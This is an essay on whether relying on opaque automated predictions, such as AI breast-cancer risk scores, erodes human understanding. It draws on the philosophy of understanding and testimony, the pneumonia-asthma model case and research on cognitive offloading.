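# Does relying on automated prediction erode human understanding?

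## The worry and the argument behind it

Doctors, engineers, students and office workers now act every day on estimates and answers from computer systems whose workings they cannot follow. The most common objection is that the systems sometimes get things wrong. Another is that people who accept an answer skip the thinking that leads to understanding, and that this loss matters even when the answer is right. The dispute over this second objection draws on philosophy (what understanding is, and why anyone should want it), the psychology of learning, and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

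Suppose two doctors tell the same patient that her chance of getting breast cancer within five years is about 2 per cent, and both are right. The first doctor worked out the figure by considering how much the patient's age, family history, genes and breast density each affect her risk. The second got it from a program that analysed her mammogram. The patient then says she was mistaken about her aunt, who never had cancer. The first doctor can revise her estimate and say roughly what the risk is now. If the second doctor has only the figure, he cannot say whether it should change, and he cannot enter the correction into the program because it uses only the image.

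In May 2025 the US regulator of medical devices, the FDA (2025), allowed the company Clairity to market such a program. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, added AI risk scores to its 2026 screening guidelines, according to AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines*. A woman with a five-year risk of 1.7 per cent or more is now considered at increased risk, and this would include the patient with two doctors.

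A real doctor who reasoned from the familiar factors, as the first doctor does, would often do worse than the program. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025) describes a test of Clairity's model on some 245,000 mammograms. Cancer was more than four times as common among women the model rated high-risk as among those it rated average (5.9 against 1.3 per cent), but the rates differed little when women were grouped by breast density alone (3.2 against 2.7). Constance Lehman, the study's senior author, attributes the model's advantage to changes in the tissue that no human eye can see. The example makes the two doctors equally accurate on purpose, so that whatever the second doctor lacks must be something other than a right answer.

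The obvious candidate is understanding, which means grasping how the parts of something depend on one another well enough to explain it and work out what would change if a part changed. Grasping a connection means being able to use it in one's own reasoning as well as accepting that it holds. Knowledge, however, can consist of a single isolated fact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why. The second doctor knows the risk in much the same way.

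### Prediction, opacity, reliance and effort

An automated prediction is an estimate, classification or recommended answer that a statistical or AI system produces. The term covers forecasts as well as risk scores and chatbots' solutions to algebra problems.

A system is opaque to a user who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the notion into the study of computer simulations. In 2009 he defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this definition does not specify which elements are relevant or what a person must know about them. He proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

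Humphreys's version usefully makes opacity relative to a person. A scoring formula can be clear to the statistician who built it and opaque to the nurse who types in the numbers. Expertise helps less with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can currently follow the steps to an output in real time. But Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, observes that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense. This is a problem for anyone who rests the whole complaint on opacity, because a doctor who phones a colleague and writes down the colleague's figure also accepts an answer without knowing how it was reached.

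Reliance means letting a system's output wholly or partly determine one's judgement or action. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress this difference in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* because a person can distrust a system and still have to use it. Effort is the deliberate mental work of reaching a judgement. Copying figures between forms for hours may exhaust a clerk without requiring much effort in this sense.

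How much of this work a person still does depends on how they use the prediction. Someone who simply accepts the system's answer needs to do almost none. Someone who works out an answer before checking it against the system's has already done the reasoning, and a disagreement may prompt more. Someone who asks the system to explain its answer and weighs the explanation is following an argument instead of finding one, and the value of doing so depends on whether the stated reasons are related to how the system got its answer.

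Real arrangements can mix checking a prediction with taking it. Under the FDA's order, doctors should consider the Clairity score only after the radiologist has finished interpreting the mammogram. This protects her own search for a tumour, but she doesn't have to estimate the risk herself, so she still takes the score's answer on risk. Experiments more often involve checking. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of when people rely on AI advice appropriately. Twenty used a protocol with several steps, in which people typically commit to an answer before they see the advice, and only four showed the advice from the start (some studies did both). We therefore learn more from this research about checking than about taking, though the worry is mostly about taking.

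### The argument in six steps

Put as a chain of premises, the worry runs as follows.

1. Understanding is more than having right answers.
2. It comes from a person's own effortful reasoning.
3. Relying on opaque predictions removes that reasoning.
4. So understanding fails to form, or fades where it had formed.
5. Understanding, or the effort itself, is valuable.
6. So reliance has a cost that accuracy alone does not show.

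Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, defends something close to this whole argument. Hila separates two ways a belief can be justified. The believer may understand the grounds on which it counts as true, or the belief may come from a source that is usually right. Language models supply only the second kind of justification, and Hila claims that their reliability itself removes people's incentive to seek the first. If so, the problem gets worse as the systems improve, unlike most problems people raise about AI. However, Hila reaches this conclusion by reasoning about justification, and whether people do stop trying to understand when good answers are easy to get is an empirical question.

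The second premise is ambiguous, because "comes from" might mean that effortful reasoning is the usual source of understanding or that it is the only one. If it is just the usual source, people who do less of the reasoning might still gain the understanding elsewhere, such as from a good teacher or a good explanation on the screen. The conclusion that understanding fails to form would then hold for only some users.

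Whether reliance removes the reasoning depends on what a person hands over. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for delegating a discrete task to a tool, as when a programmer uses a spell-checker. In 2026 Shaw and Nave coined the term cognitive surrender for a more drastic kind of reliance, which *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes as adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, bypassing both intuition and deliberate reasoning. The third premise is plausible for surrender but doubtful for much offloading. Shaw and Nave also found that surrender raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong. People may therefore feel that they understand something when they no longer do. If so, their own reports of how well they understand are weak evidence.

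Opacity also contributes at this step. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that a clinician who cannot examine the basis of a recommendation has fewer openings to question it. With a transparent system, a doctor who wanted to could at least think through the system's steps.

The fourth premise combines two different harms, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A student who has never worked out a risk estimate may never come to understand one, while an experienced doctor who stops working them out may lose an understanding she had. Sam Gilbert, who researches cognition at University College London, makes a related distinction in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), an article in *Time*. He points out that maps gave people less reason to memorise routes but left their ability to memorise them intact. If predictions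 work like maps, people will understand less because they have stopped making the effort, and they could start again.

The argument concludes only that reliance has a downside, which may be worth accepting. But one would miss that downside by looking only at whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepted every correct recommendation and rejected every wrong one would fully meet that definition, even if their understanding of the subject declined. The FDA lists "overreliance on device output" among the risks of Clairity's program, but treats it as a matter of users misinterpreting the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the worry.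 It distinguishes single errors of reliance from long-term dependency, a habit of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning, and notes that either can occur without the other.

### What reliance does and why it matters

Premises 2 to 4 together form the causal claim that relying on opaque predictions leaves people understanding less. Premise 5 is a claim about value. People often argue for the two claims together, but either can be true while the other is false.

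Even if the causal claim is true, one may not find it worrying. Ibrahim and colleagues allow that losing speed at mental arithmetic to the calculator is arguably not much of a worry, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. (A person can also lose that speed and still understand arithmetic as well as before.) In medicine, the ethicist Alex London holds a view that supports a similar conclusion. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* summarises his view as being that not every clinical decision rests on a full causal explanation, and that reliable performance across different conditions can matter more than a transparent process. Someone who agrees with London could accept that the second doctor lacks something but deny that his patient is any worse off for it.

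Now suppose the value claim is true and the causal claim is false. Doctors who used the program might spend the time it saved them reading about the disease, and end up understanding breast cancer better than their predecessors did. Their understanding would still be valuable, and relying on the program would not have eroded it. One can therefore argue that understanding is valuable without assuming anything about how predictions affect people. For instance, *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) suggests that curiosity, self-understanding and participation in a common intellectual culture may remain valued even where people no longer bear responsibility for what AI systems do.

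Pillay retells an internet fable from 2012 about a magic earring that whispers advice, which is always better than what its wearer would have thought of. The wearers lead unusually happy lives, but after they die, the parts of their brains responsible for higher decision-making turn out to have withered. In the fable, the causal claim is true and the advice is perfect, so only the question of value remains. Readers who still think something went wrong in those lives accept some version of premise 5, while those who don't should reject the argument's conclusion, however strong the evidence about learning is.

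Premise 5 is that understanding *or the effort itself* is valuable, which allows a shorter version of the argument. If effort has final value, meaning value for its own sake, then something valuable is lost as soon as reliance removes the effort, whether or not understanding suffers. If effort has only instrumental value, because of what it leads to, the whole causal chain has to hold. Experiments can test that chain, but they can't show that effort has value for its own sake. Even in testing the chain, a lower score once the tool is gone directly shows a loss of skill or memory, and it takes a further step to infer a loss of understanding.

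### From the *Phaedrus* to AI

The most famous early version of this worry is in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Socrates tells of Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented writing and promised King Thamus that it would make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replied that people who relied on writing would stop practising their own memory, and that Theuth had found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". They would read a great deal without instruction and seem to know many things they didn't. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

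Thamus's objection would apply even if the books were right, which is why the passage is a forerunner of the present argument. He predicts two losses, of memory and of wisdom, and only the loss of wisdom comes close to understanding as defined above. He offers no evidence for either. Shortly before the story, Socrates says that nobody masters the art of speaking without long toil, and that a sensible person takes on the toil for the sake of higher ends than pleasing an audience, so he values effort for what it leads to. The dialogue also contains the opposing view, that a source's truthfulness is what matters. When Phaedrus teases him for making up tales about Egypt, Socrates replies that people in the old days were content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it spoke the truth. He is defending their willingness to accept the truth from a source about as opaque as a source can be.

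The complaint returned in the 1980s with the automation of factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". With AI, the complaint has reached research mathematics. In February 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, compared AI tools to a helicopter that sets the traveller down at the destination. Schliesser takes Tao's point to be that the slow search for a proof also taught mathematicians about their tools and about how different objects and fields relate. This is a claim about understanding itself, and it rests on a practitioner's experience rather than measurement.

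People said similar things about Google and television, and Gilbert thinks anyone who repeats such a well-worn argument should explain well why this time is different. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students working on mathematics problems, offers an explanation. On its account, calculators, spreadsheets and search engines caused no comparable decline in what students retained because they left the reasoning to the student, whereas generative AI lets the student hand over the reasoning too. The study found that students retained less, and it interprets this as students surrendering their reasoning. But a student who has forgotten a method may or may not have understood it in the first place.

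## What understanding adds to a correct answer

To tell whether a student ever understood a method, one needs some account of what they had, or lacked, besides the method itself.

Philosophers distinguish between understanding why something is so, such as why a house burned down (understanding-why), and understanding a whole subject, such as the American presidency (objectual understanding). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm compares a subject that someone understands to a system whose parts depend on one another. A student who has memorised facts from a textbook may know all the parts without knowing how any of them depends on the rest.

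An oncologist can understand breast cancer well without understanding why a program gave one of her patients a risk of 2 per cent, so an opaque prediction need not harm her understanding of the disease. The worry is more serious if people come to understand subjects mainly by working out cases, because each unexplained case is then also a missed chance to learn.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding why something is so is more basic than understanding a whole subject. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Hannon lists Duncan Pritchard and Alison Hills among those who treat understanding-why as the central case, and Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig among those who start from whole subjects. He also describes a practical kind of understanding, such as that of a baseball player who may understand how to catch a fly ball without being able to say anything useful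 about how he does it. The argument about automated prediction concerns explaining things and working things out, so the player's skill largely falls outside it.

### What it takes to grasp a connection

Grimm retells the standard example, which is Pritchard's, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief correctly tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy believes him, so he knows what caused the fire, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start one. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why.

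Hills has a similar example about morality. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone believes it is wrong because a trustworthy authority said so. This person may not be able to say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers keep in better conditions.

Hills thinks that what these people lack is "cognitive control" over the connection between the reason and the thing it explains. To control a connection is to be able to manipulate it in one's own thinking. Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, sets out the six abilities that Hills has in mind. In the case of the fire, they are the abilities to:

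1. follow someone else's explanation of why the house burned down;
2. explain it in one's own words;
3. conclude from the faulty wiring that there would probably be a fire;
4. draw the matching conclusion about a similar case, such as a different fault in another house;
5. give the right explanation when told only that the house burned down;
6. give the right explanation of a similar fire.

The boy has the first ability, provided the explanation is simple, and an electrician has all six. Most people are somewhere in between, which fits Hills's view that understanding comes in degrees. She also argues that having the right beliefs does not guarantee the abilities. Someone could learn from a book that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, and still be unable to make such connections on their own.

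Grimm reaches a similar view using an example from arithmetic. Suppose you add 207 and 86 on a calculator you trust, and it shows 293. You now know the sum. If you also learned from a reliable source that this is a necessary truth, one that could not have been otherwise, you would have two true beliefs and still not see for yourself why the answer has to be 293. Grimm thinks that knowledge of causes works in the same way. A person can accept the sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring" without grasping how the wiring and the fire are related, and accepting more sentences like it does not add up to that grasp. He cites the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who draws a similar lesson about necessary truths from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise in effect points out that accepting the premises of an argument is different from seeing how the conclusion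 follows.

In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm describes what people grasp as a map of dependence. Each point on the map is something that can vary, and an arrow from one point to another means that changing the first changes the second. He calls such maps "mobile" because a person who has grasped one can change the value at any point and anticipate the effects elsewhere. The doctor who estimated the breast cancer risk herself did this when her patient corrected the story about an aunt. She changed the value for the aunt's medical history and followed the arrow to the risk. She also knew which values the change would not affect, such as the patient's age.

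Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that understanding depends on skill in using a theory. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and a sign of intelligibility is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone skilled in using the theory that gases consist of moving molecules can see that heating a gas in a sealed container makes the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. A student who can only put numbers into the gas equation gets the same answer more precisely. By de Regt's standard, a forecaster who could only run the forecasting software would not understand the weather, however good the forecasts were.

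The three accounts differ over what people grasp when they understand something. Hills says they grasp reasons and conclusions, Grimm says relations in the world, and de Regt says theories. But all three philosophers would expect someone who understands to cope with a change that nobody has told them about.

### Is understanding just more knowledge?

Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan agree that people who understand things have abilities of this sort, but deny that the abilities are special. Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial". He thinks that when scientists test possible explanations and discard the ones that fail, they do nothing that ordinary knowledge doesn't also involve.

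Sullivan makes the case by going through Hills's list. Following an explanation requires understanding sentences, which a child must be able to do to learn anything from what people say. Explaining something in one's own words is a way of answering a question, and people who merely know a fact can answer questions about it too. Sullivan thinks that drawing conclusions looks most like a distinct skill, but she compares it to a detective's skill at telling good informants from bad ones, which may have taken years to learn but gives him knowledge of ordinary facts. As for similar cases, she argues that all knowledge requires getting things right when conditions are slightly different. A driver who knows that the light is red would have noticed if it had been green. Sullivan contrasts these abilities with centring clay on a potter's wheel, which no number of instructional videos can teach, even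 to someone who understands why the clay has to be in the centre.

Sullivan's point about similar cases is less convincing when applied to automated predictions. The doctor who read a patient's risk off a program would have got a different figure from a different mammogram, and that figure might well have been right too. His answers follow the facts, much as the driver's do, but he still can't say what about the patient puts her at that risk. Sullivan could reply that he only lacks knowledge of the explanation. That seems right, but it means that someone can have a reliable source of correct answers and still lack understanding, whatever that consists of.

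Other philosophers who think that understanding is a kind of knowledge explain the difference between the boy and the electrician by how much each knows. Paulina Sliwa, for example, says a parent understands the fire better than a child because the parent knows more about why it happened. *Is Understanding Reducible?* raises a difficulty for this view. A historian's understanding of why the Roman Empire collapsed depends on a huge number of beliefs and assumptions. She has inferred some and taken others from sources of varying reliability, and it would be surprising if every one that helped her understand counted as knowledge. If some do not, she could lose one of them and understand the collapse less well without knowing any less.

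Another argument for separating understanding from knowledge involves luck. Imagine that Winston is in a room full of history books, all but one of which the government has falsified. He happens to pick up the accurate one and learns why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Kvanvig, Pritchard and Hills all think that Winston can understand this. Many philosophers would deny that he knows it, since he could so easily have picked up a false book. Hannon is unconvinced, and cites experiments by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018). In one, people read about Becky, who sees a blacksmith hit a chestnut with a hammer and sees the chestnut explode. In one version she is right that the hammer did it, but only by luck, because the heat of the anvil usually bursts the chestnuts first. Some participants judged whether she knew why the chestnut exploded and others whether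 she understood why, and the ratings did not differ significantly in any version. These results are evidence of how people use the words, which the philosophers' examples also rely on.

The argument against relying on predictions does not depend on whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Its first premise is that understanding is more than having right answers, and a philosopher who thinks understanding is a large, well-connected body of knowledge can accept that. The dispute matters more for the remedy. If the missing part is just more knowledge, a good explanation might supply it, though whether anyone can pass on understanding this way is controversial.

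### Feeling that one understands

Carl Hempel, who helped make explanation a respectable subject in the philosophy of science, was wary of tying it to understanding. Philosophers in his day tended to think of understanding as a feeling, often of familiarity. Hempel pointed out that a poor explanation can relieve someone's puzzlement as well as a good one can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of conspiracy theorists, who may have a strong sense that they understand events they are wrong about.

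De Regt answered that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and believes that he caused it. The fall makes sense to him, but he doesn't understand why it happened. A pupil invented by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén can illustrate the opposite case, understanding without the feeling. Alice has failed every assignment this year. She then works out a proof of Pythagoras's theorem on her own, but it seems to her no different from her failures. If she can see how each step leads to the next, she understands the theorem, however little confidence she has in her proof.

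J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is often a product of hindsight and overconfidence, and psychologists have since run experiments on how badly people overestimate their own understanding. Trout has also come to doubt that "understanding" names a single thing, and writes that the word may cover an "unprincipled stew" of states and capacities. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still learn from it to judge a study by what its participants were able to do, and to give little weight to whether they felt they understood.

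### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings nobody could follow. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

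The researchers also tried a less accurate system that learned rules people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project said the pattern was probably real. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the project, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. The patients probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner. This worked so well that they died less often than other people with pneumonia.

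Some invented numbers show why this matters. The death rates below are fictional.

| Patients | Where they are treated | Share who die |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary ward | 15% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 10% |

Suppose that so far every patient with asthma has gone to intensive care and everyone else has gone to the ward. The hospital then has no records of patients with asthma who were treated on the ward. A model trained on its records predicts that 5 per cent of patients with asthma will die and 10 per cent of the others, and both predictions are exactly right. Now the hospital runs short of intensive care beds and uses the model to decide who can do without one. Patients with asthma have the lowest predicted risk, so the hospital sends them to the ward. Out of every 1,000 of them, 150 die instead of 50, because the 5 per cent prediction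 was accurate only for patients with asthma who received intensive care.

A doctor who understands the pattern knows that the risk depends on both the disease and the care. On the same ward, asthma adds 5 percentage points to the 10 per cent risk that other patients face. Intensive care then takes 10 points off, and this gives the model's figure:

10 + 5 − 10 = 5

Moving the patients to the ward takes away the intensive care but leaves the asthma. The doctor can use what she knows about lungs and about how the hospital treats people to predict that more of them will die, which is enough reason to reject the plan. She can't work out the figure of 15 per cent from the hospital's records, because they include no patient with asthma on the ward. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, since asthma and intensive care always occur together in them.

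She can also foresee that an insurer could safely use the 5 per cent figure to estimate how many patients with asthma will die under the present arrangements. And she can foresee that if the hospital went ahead with its plan and trained a new model on the results, asthma would appear to raise the risk, although the disease had not changed. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, makes the same point about insurance using the real data, arguing that the model is good for that purpose but needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

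No patient was harmed in the real project, because the researchers decided not to use the neural networks. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of the same kind, perhaps about pregnant women, that nobody would notice. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but in a form that a person could find and change.

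Seeing the pattern still left its meaning uncertain. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent had died. The model graphed how much each factor contributed to the risk of death. Asthma again lowered the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but wrote that this needed further investigation. The graph looks the same whether a condition protects people or gets them better treatment, so telling which requires knowing how hospitals treat these patients.

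The hospital in the example could have avoided its mistake by using a system that reliably predicted how likely each patient was to die under each kind of care. Someone who favours automated prediction could therefore fairly say that the hospital just asked the model the wrong question. But to ask the right one, somebody first has to realise that the two questions have different answers, and a person who knows only that the model has always been right has no reason to suspect this.

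### Three tests of understanding

The doctor in the example could show she understands by explaining why patients with asthma die less often, by saying what would happen if the hospital moved them, or by noticing that the same problem might arise with pregnant women. One can test understanding of any subject in these three ways: explanation, what-if questions, and transfer, which means applying what one has learned to a new kind of case. These tests cover most of Hills's list, and someone who thinks understanding is a kind of knowledge can use them too.

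Hannon (2019) argues in *What's the Point of Understanding?* that we say people understand things mainly to pick out good explainers, which supports using explanation as a test of understanding. But people can recite explanations they don't understand. Sullivan imagines a girl who has learned from her father that old 9-volt batteries burned down their house. She tells a friend that these batteries are made differently from the ones in TV controllers and sometimes spark. The friend asks why that difference causes sparks, and she doesn't know. A tester therefore has to ask follow-up questions. Grimm thinks it is possible to understand more than one can put into words, and the test can be unfair to people who do.

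What-if questions are harder to prepare for, because the tester can choose which part to change. A good test includes some changes that make no difference, so that a person can't pass by treating everything as relevant. People who can consult the system may be able to answer by running it again with different inputs, so the tester has to take it away to measure what they understand themselves.

Transfer is the most demanding of the three. Car mechanics who understand how engines work can make sense of an engine they have never seen, but someone who has only memorised repairs for a few models probably can't. Failure is harder to interpret than success, since a person who fails may understand the principle but lack some fact about the new case. Success also means little if the new case is similar enough to the old ones to be solved from memory.

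Many studies of automation and AI assistance instead measure recall or speed, which are weaker evidence of understanding. The boy whose house burned down may always remember that the wiring was faulty without understanding the fire any better than he did that day. Someone applying a memorised rule can also answer faster than someone reasoning carefully.

Memory still matters, because people can't reason with a connection they have completely forgotten. It is also hard to imagine someone understanding a subject well while knowing hardly anything about it. Forgetting most of a subject very likely means losing some understanding of it, though merely becoming slower at it may not.

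## Whether understanding can be handed over

The second premise of the argument is that understanding comes from a person's own effortful reasoning. If one person could give another understanding just by telling them something, a machine might be able to do the same, and people could skip the reasoning without losing anything. Philosophers discuss whether understanding can be passed on this way in their work on testimony, their term for learning something from another person's word.

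### Seeing it for oneself

Telling people things is an easy way to give them knowledge. A traveller who hears from a guard that the next train comes at 4.15 now knows the time. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, thought that understanding isn't passed on this way because it involves seeing connections. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm, 2019) quotes his example of a schoolboy who knows that certain statements make up the proof of a theorem, perhaps because his teacher said so. To understand the proof, the boy must also see how the statements are connected, which Burnyeat wrote "is something one can only do for oneself".

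Linda Zagzebski agrees that people have to grasp things first-hand. She thinks the most a good teacher can do is recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student acquires it.

Alison Hills reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. On her account, understanding involves abilities, and people rarely gain an ability just from hearing how to do something. Hardly anyone has learned to swim from a textbook, for example. An expert's advice helps, but usually only when combined with practice.

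If these philosophers are right, an explanation can't hand over understanding any more than a bare prediction can. Even if a program displayed a perfectly clear explanation, the user would still have to grasp it, though that might be easy.

### "Why are you late?" "Traffic."

Grimm thinks philosophers became pessimistic about handing over understanding because they concentrated on subjects like quantum mechanics. When someone arrives late and says "Traffic", the listener immediately understands why they are late. Grimm was once waiting at Paddington station when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross. He and everyone else on the platform understood why the train was late.

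A diner who hears that a dish is spicy because the cook put jalapeños in it may have no idea how jalapeños make food spicy, so one might object that the diner hardly understands why the dish is spicy. Grimm replies that a little understanding is still understanding, just as a mild case of flu is still flu. He says he is now inclined to agree with Sliwa on this point.

Sliwa's view that understanding is a kind of knowledge suggests that people can gain understanding by being told things, since they can gain knowledge that way. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, points out a gap in this argument. People may be unable to get some kinds of knowledge by testimony, and understanding could be one of them. Settling the question requires examining what a listener must do to grasp a connection.

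Boyd says that whether understanding can be handed over depends on who is listening. Suppose a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four balls the batter can't hit, which gives the batter a free trip to first base. Someone who knows the game well only has to hear that this batter is dangerous and the next one is weak, but a newcomer who hears the same explanation still has to work out how those facts explain the pitcher's choice. Boyd says the experienced fan can "slot in" the new information among connections he already grasps, so he understands the choice as soon as he understands the sentence.

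These examples are convincing, but the listener in each one already knows the important connection. Anyone who understands the answer "Traffic" already knows how traffic delays people and can say what would have happened on an empty road. The speaker only fills in a value on what Grimm would call the listener's existing map of dependence. The boy whose house burned down had no such map, so the fire chief's equally true answer left him puzzled. Burnyeat could accept all this, and Grimm still holds that no amount of coaxing guarantees that another person will see a connection.

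"Traffic" also names a cause. A program that reports only a 2 per cent risk of cancer gives the outcome without the cause, and even a doctor with an excellent map can't tell from the figure which factors produced it.

Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, questions whether being first-hand makes understanding special. Belief is first-hand too, since nobody can believe something for you, yet people gain knowledge from each other all the time. Understanding may also require something that testimony can't give, but it doesn't follow that testimony can't give people understanding. Knowledge has a similar requirement, because it requires concepts. In an example of Grimm's, Carlo tells Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones. Robin needs some idea of what phonemes and allophones are to learn this, but if she has that, she can learn it from Carlo.

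Hazlett also thinks the abilities on Hills's list result from understanding and are not part of it. Someone who has found the light switch in a dark hotel room by groping for it can find it again because she now knows where it is. Similarly, people can predict what a climate policy would do because they understand why the climate is changing.

Hazlett's comparison with belief shows that the listener has to do something in both cases, but it doesn't show that the task is the same. To learn from the fire chief that the wiring was faulty, the boy needs to follow a sentence and trust the chief. To understand the fire, he also needs to be able to reason from the wiring to the flames. He doesn't have that ability yet, whether it is part of understanding or a result of it.

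### Being led through each step

Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, argues that people can guide each other through the whole process of coming to understand something. She imagines someone who is baffled by news of giant locusts in northern Italy. He knows that the climate is warming but hasn't connected the two. A better-informed friend supplies the connection by explaining that the Po valley is drying out and that many animals are moving north. When he then suspects that pesticide companies released the locusts to increase their sales, the friend gives him a reason to reject that idea by pointing out that farmers would probably bring in pheasants to eat the insects rather than poison the soil with pesticides.

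Malfatti's other examples come from Sherlock Holmes. In one, Holmes examines a dead woman in London and says she travelled from Cardiff within the past three hours. He explains to Watson that her coat is damp although it hasn't rained in London, and that she turned up her collar but left her umbrella dry, so the wind must have been too strong to use it. The coat would have dried on a longer journey, and Cardiff was the only place within range with that weather. Watson could never have worked this out himself. But once he has followed the reasoning, he no longer has to take Holmes's word for the conclusion, and he could see that the inference would fail if it had rained in London that morning.

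In a second case, Holmes works out that an escaped orangutan climbed through a window and killed a woman in a locked flat. Watson follows the theory but relies on Holmes's judgement that no other explanation is better. Malfatti thinks Watson understands the death, but that Holmes deserves most of the credit. She grants that Watson had to understand the theory himself. His understanding is also weaker where he relied on trust, because he might not know whether to switch if new evidence favoured a rival theory.

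In *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, Greco (2018) describes a course of history lectures as a kind of extended testimony. He takes understanding to be systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another, and thinks that universities exist partly to pass it on. His argument is about what teaching can do in principle, and he offers no data on how many students leave a lecture understanding its subject.

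Greco adds that the best teaching also trains students to produce knowledge. He thinks the purpose of a chemistry practical is to learn how to run experiments. If the purpose were to find out for oneself what happens when certain substances mix, students would miss something with every experiment they didn't run. Similarly, if a program explained all its predictions well, its users might understand every case it had explained but be unable to work out a new one.

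### What "needs effort" could mean

Teachers can save their students a great deal of work, then, but does understanding always require some? The claim that it needs effort could mean at least three things:

- **Effort is part of the definition.** Nothing counts as understanding unless the person worked for it.
- **Effort is the usual cause.** People normally come to understand things by working them out, but they could do so in other ways.
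- **Effort is a frequent companion.** People who understand a subject have often worked hard at it, but the work isn't what made them understand. Perhaps curious people both study more and pick things up more easily.

The argument about automated prediction depends heavily on how effort relates to understanding. If effort is part of the definition of understanding, anything that removes the effort prevents understanding, and no experiment is needed to show this. If effort is the usual cause, removing it is risky unless something else takes its place. If effort only accompanies understanding, people could give it up and understand just as much.

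Adam Carter and Emma Gordon use an example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to show that understanding can be easy. A man's tumble-dryer won't start, and when he notices that it is unplugged, he immediately understands why. In a similar example from Hazlett, you come home to find your pillow in tatters and your dog chewing a scrap of it.

Someone who thinks effort is part of the definition could reply that the man made that effort earlier, when he learned about plugs and electricity. Boyd makes a related point about experts, using Pritchard's example of the golfer Tiger Woods. A long putt is easy for Woods, but only because he overcame many obstacles while developing his skill.

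A thought experiment suggests that understanding doesn't require past effort. A woman who has never studied wiring takes a pill that gives her an electrician's grasp of it. The next morning she can explain why a house burned down, say whether a different fuse would have prevented the fire, and find the fault in a house she has never seen. Anyone who denies that she understands the fire has to say that she and the electrician differ in understanding even though they can reason about the fire equally well.

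Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how a person came to grasp something. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a history book into a truth, and thinks this reader could understand the history. Pritchard requires a grasp to come from a reliable source or method, which would exclude the lucky reader. A pill designed by people who know about wiring could meet this requirement, because a source can be reliable without requiring any effort from the learner.

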